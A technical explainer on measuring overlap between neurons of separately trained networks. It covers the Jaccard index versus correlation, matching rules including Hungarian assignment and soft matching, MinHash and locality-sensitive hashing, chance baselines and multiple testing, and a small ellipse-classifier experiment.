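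They then tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow (for instance, by deleting half of the positive cases at random) or too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change. Only five passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine, the Jaccard index, the F1-score (another name for Dice) and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Showing people a neuron's strongest examples and asking whether a label fits them failed, because this doesn't check whether other inputs that fit the label also activate the neuron.

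These tests compare a neuron with a label, so a label that is too broad or too narrow is wrong. Between two neurons, partial containment may be a real finding. For example, a second network may have split a dog feature into breeds. Each breed neuron then has a low Jaccard index with the dog neuron, even though nearly all the inputs that activate it also activate the dog neuron (a containment near 1). It makes sense to rank candidates by the Jaccard index and to check containment in both directions before concluding that a neuron has no counterpart.

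### Reading a score

If every activation set consists of a neuron's k strongest inputs, all the sets have the same size and the ceiling disappears. When two neurons share m of their k inputs, the union has 2k − m members, and

$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m}.$$

When two sets each contain k = 100 inputs, sharing 50 inputs gives a Jaccard index (J) of 0.33, sharing 67 gives 0.50 and sharing 90 gives 0.82. If the sets share m inputs, the shared fraction of each set, called its containment, is m/k. J is lower than this fraction unless the sets are identical or disjoint.

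*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats two neighbouring latents as potentially redundant when their Jaccard index exceeds 0.5. If the two latents fire equally often, this means they share more than two thirds of the inputs that activate each one. In one autoencoder trained on CLIP, about 1,700 latents had a neighbour above this cut-off.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used a lower threshold in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared latents from two language models of different design over 10 million tokens, counting any activation above zero as firing. The best matches they found had indices between 0.23 and 0.41, and they called a pair aligned if its index was above 0.35. At that threshold, two latents that fire equally often share about half of their tokens. That could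 be a substantial overlap for rare latents, but it is far from identical firing. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold from the range of scores they observed, and they note that there is not yet a baseline from random pairs to compare it with.

Balcells and colleagues show randomly chosen pairs of latents from neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with labels written by GPT-3.5. In a pair with J = 0.21, one label was about inclusion and the other about inclusivity and unity. At 0.49, both labels were about seriousness and urgency, and at 0.92 both were about financial derivatives. These examples give only a rough sense of what different values mean, because there are only about two pairs at each level and the labels are often inaccurate.

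### Correlation of activation strengths

The Jaccard index ignores how strongly a neuron fires. Pearson correlation uses the strengths. If neuron u has activation uₙ on input n and average activation ū, and likewise for v, the correlation over N inputs is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}(u_n-\bar u)(v_n-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}(u_n-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}(v_n-\bar v)^2}}.$$

The correlation between two neurons' activations ranges from −1 to 1, and is high when inputs that raise one neuron's activation above its average tend to raise the other's above its average too.

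Correlation is the more common choice for comparing separately trained networks. The studies by Li and colleagues and by Dravid and colleagues use it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also uses it, to compare SAE latents, and weights every input equally, including those with zero activation. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single set of latents for several language models and uses correlation to check whether a latent's activation strengths agree across models. It also keeps the zeros, because a latent that fires in one model but not in another is a real disagreement.

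The two measures can contradict each other completely, as a sample of ten images and three neurons shows:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron p | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron q | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons p and q are both active on only one of the seven images that activate either of them, so J = 0.14, but their correlation is 0.97. Neurons p and s are active on the same four images, so J = 1, but their correlation is only 0.06.

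The correlation between p and q is high mainly because of image 1, which contributes 91% of the sum in the numerator. Without that image, the correlation falls from 0.97 to −0.5. The Jaccard index falls only from 0.14 to 0, because it counts image 1 no more than any other image. This resistance to outliers is the main advantage of discarding strength. Both measures are insensitive to scale, but the index also ignores any other distortion of the strengths that doesn't change which inputs are active.

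Something like the p and q case may occur in real models. Balcells and colleagues printed example pairs of latents for correlation. In one pair, with r = 0.76, one latent's label was about technical jargon and the other's was about musical instruments and genres. In another, with r = 0.71, the labels were about the surname "Mul" and the city of Varanasi. A few tokens that strongly activate both latents could produce such scores, although poor labels could also explain the mismatch.

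The Jaccard index loses information by ignoring activation strength. It treats p and s as identical, even though the image that activates p most strongly barely activates s. The difference between an activation of 1 and one of 10 also affects the next layer. If image 1 shows a dog and image 4 a cat, we might hesitate to call p and s the same detector.

The index also depends on the threshold. Balcells and colleagues counted a neuron as active only at 20% of its maximum or above. Under that rule, the activations of 1 no longer count. Neurons p and q are then both active on image 1 alone, so they score 1. Neurons p and s score 0, because p is active only on image 1 and s on image 4. This reverses the ranking of the two pairs, which now agrees with the correlation. A match is therefore more convincing if it holds at several thresholds rather than just one.

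There is a compromise that keeps both the overlap and the strengths. For non-negative activations, one adds up the smaller of the two values on each input and divides by the sum of the larger values:

$$J_w=\frac{\sum_n\min(u_n,v_n)}{\sum_n\max(u_n,v_n)}.$$

Kosub shows that the corresponding distance still satisfies the triangle inequality. This weighted index gives 0.63 for p and q and 0.18 for p and s. But it depends on scale. Neuron B from the XOR network and a copy with activations a tenth as large would score 0.1, although they do the same job. Dividing each neuron's activations by their maximum removes this dependence, but then a single extreme input can change the score.

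Li and colleagues checked their correlation results against *mutual information*, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's and can detect nonlinear relationships. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures. Both use activation strength, so we can't tell from this check how much the matches would change with the Jaccard index.

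### Overlapping inputs or overlapping neurons

Many papers report a "Jaccard overlap" of activations and mean something else by it. The two meanings use the same table of zeros and ones but read it in different directions. Here is the table for the XOR network:

| | (−1,−1) | (+1,−1) | (−1,+1) | (+1,+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing rows shows whether two neurons fire on the same inputs, and gave the earlier score of 1/3 for A and B. Comparing columns shows whether two inputs activate the same neurons. The inputs (−1,−1) and (+1,+1) both activate B alone, so J = 1. The network also gives the same answer for (+1,−1) and (−1,+1), but they have J = 0 because the first activates no neuron and the second activates both A and B.

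Column comparisons are useful for studying how one network organises its inputs. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* averages the index over 8,192 pairs of inputs from the same group and subtracts the average for pairs from different groups. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether the sets of active SAE latents reflect human ratings of how typical an example is of a concept. The correlation was weak with these ratings but often strong with the similarity of the model's original activations.

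Tasks can take the place of single inputs. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. The overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Because they selected neurons by effect rather than activity, a neuron that fires constantly during a task but hardly affects the answer would be left out.

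A high column overlap doesn't show which neurons correspond in two networks. Comparing columns requires the same list of neurons on both sides, which separately trained networks don't have. Comparing rows requires only the same list of inputs, which researchers can supply. Han and colleagues compared six models by computing the overlaps between tasks inside each one. Pairs of tasks ranked similarly by overlap across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. So the models divide up the tasks in similar ways, but this comparison doesn't match neurons across models.

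## How are the scores turned into pairs of neurons, and at what cost?

Scoring every neuron in one layer against every neuron in another gives a table of Jaccard indices. A matching rule turns the table into pairs, and two reasonable rules can produce completely different pairs from the same table.

Suppose 15 inputs go through two networks. In network A, neuron a1 fires on inputs 4–13 and a2 on inputs 1–10. In network B, b1 fires on inputs 3–12 and b2 on inputs 6–15. Each neuron fires on ten inputs, so two neurons that share m of them score m/(20 − m):

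| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| a2 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

### Best partners, mutual partners and one-to-one assignment

The simplest rule matches each neuron in A to its highest-scoring partner in B. Both a1 and a2 are then matched to b1, and b2 is left unmatched. If we start from B instead, b1 and b2 are both matched to a1. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) calls this rule semi-matching and notes that the result depends on which network we start from. The rule requires only that each starting neuron has a counterpart somewhere, and several neurons can share one, so it suits questions like "does anything in B do what a2 does?"

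The mutual nearest neighbours rule is stricter because it pairs two neurons only if each is the other's best match. In the example, this leaves only a1 and b1. Unless there are ties, the pair with the highest score in the table is always kept. *Rosetta Neurons* used this rule with correlation as the score. A neuron with a close counterpart can still go unmatched if that counterpart has a slightly better match. Neurons a2 and b1 share eight of their ten inputs, but a2 is unmatched because b1 scores higher with a1.

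One-to-one assignment uses each neuron at most once and picks the pairing with the highest total score. Pairing a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 gives 0.82 + 0.33 = 1.15, while pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 gives 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33. The rule therefore picks the second pairing, even though a1 and b1 have the highest score in the table, because matching them would leave a2 and b2 with a score of only 0.33.

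One-to-one matching makes sense if the two layers are noisy reorderings of each other, because then every neuron has exactly one true counterpart and a high total score is evidence for the whole pairing. Merging two networks also requires one-to-one matching. *Safe Crossover* explains that if one rearranges network B by giving each neuron in network A its best partner, some of B's neurons appear twice and others disappear, so the rearranged network may no longer compute the same function. *REPAIR* (2022), a paper on merging, adds that in networks with residual connections, one can't reorder the layers independently without changing what the network computes. These connections add a layer's activations to those of a later layer entry by entry.

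In practice, the rules disagree less often than in this small example. With correlation as the score, Li and colleagues found that best partners and one-to-one assignment gave the same pairs for most units, especially the highly correlated ones. Running both rules takes little extra work, and the pairs on which they disagree deserve more suspicion.

### How the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment

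Two layers of 2,048 neurons allow 2,048! one-to-one pairings, too many to try. The *Hungarian algorithm*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing in roughly M³ steps for M neurons per layer. Kutomanov uses it to minimise the total Jaccard distance. In the example, the distances are 0.18 and 0.33 for a1, and 0.33 and 0.67 for a2.

The algorithm first subtracts each row's smallest entry from every entry in that row. This leaves 0 and 0.15 for a1, and 0 and 0.33 for a2. It then does the same for each column, which leaves 0 and 0 for a1, and 0 and 0.18 for a2. Every one-to-one pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so each subtraction lowers every pairing's total by the same amount and doesn't change which pairing has the lowest total. No entry is negative, so a pairing made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total. The only such pairing matches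 a1 with b2 and a2 with b1.

Larger tables often don't have enough zeros in separate rows and columns at this point. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. It subtracts the smallest uncovered entry from every uncovered entry, adds it to each entry where two lines cross, and looks again for a pairing made of zeros.

### Forced pairs and leftover neurons

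If two layers have the same number of neurons, one-to-one assignment pairs all of them, whether or not they have counterparts. For example, one of the two XOR solutions from earlier contains neurons A and B, and the other contains A and C. The two A neurons score 1. B and C never fire on the same input, so they score 0, but assignment still pairs them because no other neurons are left.

The average score of these two pairs is 0.5. Two mediocre matches that each score 0.5 would have the same average as this combination of one perfect match and one neuron with no counterpart. Kutomanov's *LayerDistance* averages the Jaccard distances of the matched pairs, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

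LayerDistance also leaves out neurons when the layers differ in size, because assignment gives each neuron in the smaller layer one partner and the average covers only those pairs. If a layer of 2,048 neurons contains exact counterparts of all 32 neurons in a smaller layer, the distance is zero, whatever the other 2,016 do. Kutomanov acknowledges that some uses may need a penalty for unmatched neurons. The average also excludes neurons discarded before matching, which are those that are silent or always active and all but one of any group with identical signatures. The score of every pair and the number of neurons left out are more informative than the average.

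Dropping pairs below a cut-off after running the assignment doesn't bring back good pairs that the assignment has already broken up. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.7 would delete both crossed pairs and leave nothing, even though a1 and b1 score 0.82. It is better to let the optimisation leave neurons unmatched, by maximising the sum of J − c over the pairs we keep, where c is a fixed penalty per pair. With c = 0.6, a1 and b1 alone contribute 0.22 and the two crossed pairs together contribute 0.13, so only a1 and b1 are matched. With c = 0.4, the crossed pairs have the higher total and are matched instead. The matching thus depends on c, and results that hold across a range of values deserve more trust.

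Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, make a similar change to soft matching, the rule described next, by allowing neurons to be left unmatched. They argue that forcing every neuron into a match makes similarity scores sensitive to noise and outliers. In simulations with outliers, their version preserved the correct matches.

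### Soft matching for layers of unequal size

The simpler rules can give very misleading scores when one layer is much wider than another, because a wide enough layer tends to look similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example in which layers X and Y have three neurons each and are uncorrelated with each other. Layer Z has six neurons and contains a perfect counterpart for every neuron in X and in Y. Best-partner averaging and one-to-one assignment both give a score of 1 between X and Z, 1 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Y.

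Soft matching treats the problem as one of moving goods between warehouses. Each of the N<sub>X</sub> neurons in one layer has 1/N<sub>X</sub> units to send, and each of the N<sub>Z</sub> neurons in the other must receive 1/N<sub>Z</sub>. A neuron may split what it sends. If P<sub>uv</sub> is the amount that u sends to v, and s(u,v) is their similarity, the score is

$$\max_{P\ge 0}\sum_{u,v}P_{uv}\,s(u,v)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_v P_{uv}=\frac{1}{N_X},\qquad\sum_u P_{uv}=\frac{1}{N_Z}.$$

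Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3, but only 1/6 can be assigned to its counterpart in Z. The remaining 1/6 must be assigned to neurons it doesn't resemble, so X and Z score 0.5. The score is the same whether X is matched to Z or Z to X.

Khosla and Williams use correlation or Euclidean distance. The Jaccard index also works, and because the Jaccard distance is a metric, the average distance under the best soft matching also obeys the triangle inequality. If the layers are equally wide, splitting neurons has no benefit, and the best matching is an ordinary one-to-one assignment. Otherwise, the network simplex algorithm, a standard method for transport problems, finds the optimum, as in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025). *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*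 (2025) matches layers and neurons at the same time.

The equal weights are a weak point. Consider again the XOR network in which two identical half-strength neurons replace B. It computes the same function as the original. Soft matching requires the original's A to send 1/2, but the copy's A takes only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 goes to a copy of B, with which A has a Jaccard index of 1/3. The total is

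$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot 1\approx 0.89.$$

The best-partner rule gives a score of 1 in both directions. So a soft-matching score below 1 can mean that the networks divide the same features among different numbers of neurons, not necessarily that a feature is missing.

### Matching groups of neurons

Sometimes a neuron in one network corresponds to a group of neurons in the other. Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may use different numbers of units to span the same subspace of activations, which would explain why a neuron's best partner sometimes differs from the one it gets in a one-to-one assignment. Superposition causes a related problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) considers models that may spread the same features over their neurons in different arrangements, and soft matching is sensitive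 to the arrangement.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) matches a group of neurons in one network to a group in the other if linear combinations of either group's activations can reproduce the activations of every neuron in the other group, within a chosen error. An algorithm can find the largest match quickly, but that match isn't very informative, since two whole layers may match just because both retain most of the information in the input. Small matches are more useful, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for finding one minimal match that contains a chosen neuron, meaning a match the algorithm can't shrink further without losing that neuron. Listing all the minimal matches can take time exponential in their number.

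This method uses activation strengths, but a version based on overlap could compare a neuron's activation set with the union of several neurons' sets. If a dog neuron fires on 100 images and four breed neurons in the other network each fire on a different 25 of them, each breed neuron scores 0.25, but their union scores 1. The search needs a restriction, because a union of enough neurons can approximate almost any set. One option is to admit only neurons with high containment in the target, which would keep the breed neurons and exclude unrelated ones.

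### Computing every score exactly

All these rules start from the table of scores. If S<sub>A</sub> is the table of zeros and ones with one row per neuron of network A and one column per input, and S<sub>B</sub> is the same for network B, a single matrix product gives every intersection:

$$(S_A S_B^{\mathsf T})_{uv}=\sum_n S_{A,un}\,S_{B,vn}=|U\cap V|.$$

Each term is 1 if both neurons fire on input n and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, the product has rows (9, 8) and (8, 5). Computing the unions doesn't require another pass through the data, because |U ∪ V| = |U| + |V| − |U ∩ V|. *Communication-Efficient Jaccard Similarity for High-Performance Distributed Genome Comparisons* (2019) computes overlaps between genomes in the same way, multiplying one table by its own transpose because all the genomes belong to one collection.

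Intersections also add up across batches of inputs. One can run a thousand inputs through both networks, add the product to a running total and discard the activations, so memory isn't much of a constraint.

For two layers of 2,048 neurons and 2 million inputs, the product takes about 8.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications. Kutomanov considers this impractical and uses hashing instead, but that seems too pessimistic, since a data-centre graphics processor can do more than 10<sup>14</sup> low-precision multiplications a second. Sparse firing reduces the work in the exact calculation further. If each neuron fires on 1% of inputs, about 20 neurons per layer are active on any one input, so only about 420 pairs need their counts increased, instead of 4.2 million. The whole count then takes under a billion steps.

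Hashing is more attractive for comparing many networks with one another, or for layers so wide that even listing all the pairs takes a lot of computation. For example, two sparse autoencoders with a million latents each have 10<sup>12</sup> pairs between them.

### How MinHash estimates the Jaccard index

*MinHash*, which Andrei Broder published in 1997 and which the AltaVista search engine used to remove duplicate web pages, replaces each activation set with a short list of numbers called a *sketch*. It works as follows:

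1. Put all the inputs in a random order, and give each a rank from first to last.
2. For each neuron, record the lowest rank among the inputs that activate it.
3. Repeat with K different random orders, using the same orders for both networks.
4. Estimate the Jaccard index of two neurons as the share of the K orders in which their recorded ranks agree.

The table below shows the sketches of the four neurons in the worked example, with K = 4. For readability, it lists which input came first instead of that input's rank. Either works as long as the choice is consistent (Leskovec, 2025, *CS246*, Stanford lecture slides).

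| Random order begins | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 9, … | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 13, 3, … | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 1, 15, 12, … | 12 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 8, … | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Neurons a1 and b1 agree in three of the four orders, which gives an estimate of 0.75, while their true index is 0.82. Neurons a1 and b2 also agree in three, but their true index is 0.67, so four orders are too few to tell these pairs apart.

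The estimate works because two sets U and V have the same minimum rank with probability J, by the argument used earlier for the triangle inequality. Each input in U ∪ V is equally likely to have the lowest rank, and the recorded ranks agree exactly when the lowest-ranked input lies in both sets.

Shuffling 2 million inputs hundreds of times would be slow, so programs use *hash functions*, simple formulas that turn an input's number into a scrambled one. Leskovec describes an implementation that needs only one pass through the data. It keeps one slot for each combination of neuron and hash function. Whenever an input makes a neuron fire, the program computes the input's hash values and stores each one in its slot if it is lower than the value already there.

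### How long the sketch must be

Each hash function gives a match with probability J and a mismatch with probability 1 − J. The estimate Ĵ is the average of K such results. If the hash functions are independent, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J)=\frac{J(1-J)}{K}.$$

With K = 512, the standard deviation is at most 0.022, which it reaches at J = 0.5. Halving it takes four times as many hash functions.

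For matching, the order of the scores often matters more than their values, and Kutomanov derives how large K must be to preserve it. Take two pairs of neurons whose true Jaccard distances differ by δ. The estimates can come out in the wrong order only if the smaller distance is overestimated by at least δ/2, or the larger is underestimated by at least δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each error to

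$$\exp\!\left(-2K(\delta/2)^2\right)=\exp(-K\delta^2/2).$$

The chance that at least one of them happens is at most twice this. Setting 2 exp(−Kδ²/2) ≤ α, where α is the failure probability we are willing to accept, and solving for K gives

$$K\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\delta^2}.$$

For 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the numerator is about 7.38, so ordering two scores that differ by δ = 0.1 takes 738 hash functions, and a difference of 0.05 takes about 2,950. Kutomanov's test on two trained networks used K = 512, which guarantees the order only for gaps of about 0.12 or more. In the worked example, that would be enough to separate 0.82 from 0.67, but not 0.82 from 0.75.

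The guarantee is conservative. If the two estimates have independent errors and both indices are near 0.5, a normal approximation suggests that 512 hash functions will correctly order two indices that differ by 0.05 about 94% of the time. But the guarantee covers only one comparison, and a matching involves many. By the union bound, about 3,800 hash functions are enough to estimate all 4.2 million scores between two layers of 2,048 neurons to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

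Choosing the best of many noisy scores also favours pairs whose estimates happen to be too high. This is easy to correct after the matching by computing the exact Jaccard index of the selected pairs from the full activation sets, since there are only a few thousand such pairs.

The table breaks down the computation for 2 million inputs, two layers of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs each, and K = 512. The figures are for neurons that fire on half of the inputs, as ReLU neurons sometimes do.

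| Stage | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| Compute activations in both layers | 4.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Score all pairs exactly | 8.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Build sketches for both layers | 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Score all pairs from sketches | 2.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Find the best assignment | 8.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |

Scoring from sketches takes about 4,000 times fewer steps than scoring exactly, but one has to build the sketches first, and computing the activations takes just as many steps as before. For a single comparison of two layers, the total only halves, from about 12.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps to 6.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and graphics processors are much better at matrix products than at hashing. Reusing the sketches saves more, because comparing 100 networks with one another takes 4,950 comparisons but only 100 rounds of sketching.

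### Avoiding most pairs with bands

Even with sketches, scoring every pair takes time proportional to the square of the number of neurons. *Locality-sensitive hashing* avoids this by finding the pairs worth scoring. It cuts each sketch into b bands of r numbers and, for each band, puts the neuron in a bucket whose address is those r numbers. Two neurons that share a bucket in any band become a candidate pair, and the program scores only these pairs. The work therefore grows with the number of neurons and candidate pairs.

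Two neurons with Jaccard index J agree on all r numbers of a band with probability J<sup>r</sup>. They therefore disagree somewhere in all b bands with probability (1 − J<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>, and become candidates with probability

$$1-(1-J^r)^b.$$

As J rises, this probability climbs steeply from near zero to near one, and b and r determine where. Leskovec works through 20 bands of 5, a good choice for finding near-duplicate documents. The table compares it with 70 bands of 3:

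| Jaccard index | Candidate with 20 bands of 5 | Candidate with 70 bands of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 0.35 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 99.99% |
| 0.80 | 99.96% | almost 100% |

The best matches that Nagaraj and colleagues found between latents of two language models had Jaccard indices between 0.23 and 0.41. The document-search setting of 20 bands of 5 would miss most of them. With 70 bands of 3, nearly all pairs above 0.35 become candidates, and the extra work is modest. An unrelated pair with J = 0.01 has a 0.007% chance of becoming a candidate, so 600 million such pairs would produce about 42,000 candidates to check.

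When each neuron is matched to its best partner, a missed pair harms only the two neurons in that pair. One-to-one assignment needs a value for every cell of the table, and if missing scores count as zero, one missed pair can change the partners of several other neurons.

### NeuroCartography, a large-scale use of hashing

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) used both techniques to group neurons that respond to the same thing. It compared neurons within each layer of one network, the image classifier InceptionV1, using the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. The same hashing would work between two networks, provided both were run on the same images and their neurons were hashed with the same functions.

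The grouping has two stages. In the first, each neuron's set consists of the 200 images that activate it most strongly anywhere in the picture. Park and colleagues hashed these sets with 2,000 bands of 3, a filter so permissive that two neurons sharing only 36 of their 200 images (J = 0.10) still become candidates 86% of the time. With hashing, the program doesn't have to compare every pair, but it saves no space, because each sketch has 6,000 numbers, 30 times as many as the set it describes.

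A car detector and a road detector often respond to the same photographs, so the second stage compares where in an image neurons activate. For each preliminary group, Park and colleagues sampled up to 100 of the group's top images. On each image, they took the set of positions where each neuron's activation is above zero and hashed these sets with 20 bands of 15. Two neurons stay grouped if they share a bucket on at least one image.

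The first stage grouped neurons that detect curves at different angles, because pictures full of curves activate all of them. The second stage separated these neurons, which fire at different places along a curve.

The "at least one image" condition lets the second stage group neurons with less overlap than its bands suggest. Two neurons with a Jaccard index of 0.7 on an image have only a 9% chance of sharing a bucket for that image. If they overlap that much on all 100 images and the hash results are independent, they are almost certain to share a bucket at least once. With an index of 0.5 and the same assumptions, the chance is still 6%. Park and colleagues chose the band sizes by checking how coherent the resulting groups were, so the settings don't correspond to a particular threshold of overlap.

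The whole analysis took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors. Computing the activations for all the images took about five hours, and the researchers had to do it twice. Each of the other steps, including the hashing, took less than an hour.

To check the groups, the researchers showed people typical image patches for six neurons at a time. Usually, five came from one group and the sixth was an intruder from elsewhere in the network. In some trials, all six were random. The 244 participants selected the patches they thought belonged together, or none, and made 3,374 judgments in total. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for groups made by NeuroCartography and 6.1% for groups picked by hand. With random neurons, the rate of false inclusions was 30.6%.

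The researchers also scored each neuron by the share of people who included it. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a true group member scores higher than an intruder) was 0.91 for the automatic groups and 0.97 for the hand-picked ones. The people saw only patches that strongly activate each neuron, so their judgments don't show how similar the neurons are on weaker inputs.

NeuroCartography can't split a polysemantic neuron between groups. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, but NeuroCartography can't use part of its activation set to group it with cat neurons and another part to group it with car neurons. One-to-one assignment between networks has the same limitation because it gives each neuron a single partner. Soft matching can divide a neuron's weight among several partners, but it does this to account for differences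 in layer size, not to separate the features within the neuron.

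## How much overlap would arise without any shared learning?

Every matching rule produces some score, even for two networks that have nothing in common. To interpret that score, we need to know what score unrelated neurons would get.

Suppose neuron u fires on a share p of all inputs, neuron v fires on a share q, and whether one fires says nothing about whether the other does. Both then fire on a share pq of the inputs, and at least one fires on p + q − pq. The chance level of the Jaccard index is therefore

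$$J_0=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove this for records of which species live in which places, and their argument also applies to neurons. Each input that activates at least one of the two neurons has the same probability, J₀, of activating both, so the average share that activates both is J₀ however many such inputs the sample contains.

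| u fires on | v fires on | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 96% | 95% | 0.91 |

So the meaning of an index depends on how often the neurons fire. An index of 0.33 is strong evidence of a relationship between two neurons that each fire on 1% of inputs, but no evidence if they each fire on half. The last row has the frequencies of the almost-always-active pair from earlier, whose index was 0.97. Chung and colleagues subtract the chance level to get a *centred* index, which is only 0.06 for that pair.

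The formula also gives an estimate of chance overlap for the language models that Nagaraj and colleagues compared without a random baseline. Two unrelated latents that fire equally often reach the threshold of 0.35 on average only if each fires on about 52% of tokens. SAE latents usually fire far less often, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any one pair that reaches the threshold.

The index for individual pairs varies around the chance level. If n inputs activate at least one of the two neurons, its standard deviation is √(J₀(1 − J₀)/n). (The large-sample variance printed by Chung and colleagues has an extra factor that doesn't follow from their derivation and that halves the variance for neurons that fire half the time.) The scatter is worst for neurons that rarely fire. With 1,000 images and two unrelated neurons that each fire on 1% of them, n is only about 20. Roughly one such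 pair in ten shares at least one image, and a single shared image gives an index of about 0.05, ten times the chance level.

### Searching through millions of pairs

Matching looks for the highest scores in a large table, so rare coincidences matter more than the average. Suppose two networks have 10,000 neurons each, and we describe every neuron by the 100 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most. There are 100 million pairs. Two unrelated sets share 0.2 images on average, and the probability that they share exactly m is

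$$P(m)=\binom{100}{m}\binom{49{,}900}{100-m}\bigg/\binom{50{,}000}{100}.$$

This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses it to test the Jaccard overlap between sets of ten attention heads in a language model. Chung and colleagues warn that p-values based on it can be inaccurate for species records. But in our example every set has exactly 100 members, so the formula is exact.

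| Images shared, at least | Jaccard index | Unrelated pairs that reach it, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.015 | 109,000 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 187 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.000001 |

The probability that a single pair chosen in advance shares five images by chance is about two in a million, so someone who tests only that pair can be confident that the overlap is not due to chance. But a search of the whole table should turn up 187 such overlaps by chance. The best-partner rule has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a neuron's best partner among 10,000 unrelated ones usually shares three or four images with it, 15 to 20 times the average.

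A simple correction is to multiply each pair's p-value by the number of pairs searched. By the union bound, this is valid even though the 100 million scores come from the same images and so aren't independent. Methods that combine p-values, such as Fisher's method, often assume independence. For this reason, *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) avoids Fisher's method and instead reports the largest p-value in each task. In our example, a pair needs at least eight shared images to be significant at the 5% level after the correction.

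A pair that shares ten images easily passes a test against chance, since we would expect about one such pair in a million repetitions of the whole search. But 90 of each neuron's 100 images don't appear in the other's set. One neuron might respond to cows and the other to grass, and their sets would overlap because cows often stand on grass, even though the neurons detect different things. With enough inputs, even a tiny overlap above chance becomes statistically significant.

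Ratios to chance can mislead in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) selected, for each of six text generators, the neurons most useful for recognising its text. The sets for different generators overlapped about 24 times as much as random sets of the same size. But each set has 45 to 62 of 9,216 neurons, so the index expected by chance is about 0.003, and 24 times that is roughly 0.07.

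Repeating the selection for a single generator gave an index between 0.67 and 0.76. This is a large overlap, but every repetition used the same network and largely the same texts, so random sets are a very weak comparison.

### Kutomanov's experiment

Kutomanov tested the complete procedure, from activation sets to one-to-one assignment, on two small networks. Each network classified a point in the plane, given its two coordinates, as inside or outside the ellipse x₁²/9 + x₂²/16 = 1. Each had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons, with incoming weight vectors held at length 1, and one sigmoid output neuron. The inputs were the 16,000 points described earlier, from the square between −10 and +10. Kutomanov trained both networks on 80% of the points for 20 passes, and both reached an accuracy of about 0.99 on the rest. The ellipse covers 9% of the square, so classifying every point as outside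 would have given an accuracy of about 0.91.

Kutomanov plotted the 32 boundary lines of each network, and neurons with the same position in the two layers had different lines. The matching then compared the overlap of all 1,024 pairs of neurons, first estimating it with MinHash sketches of 512 numbers and then computing it exactly. The MinHash estimates were off by 0.014 on average.

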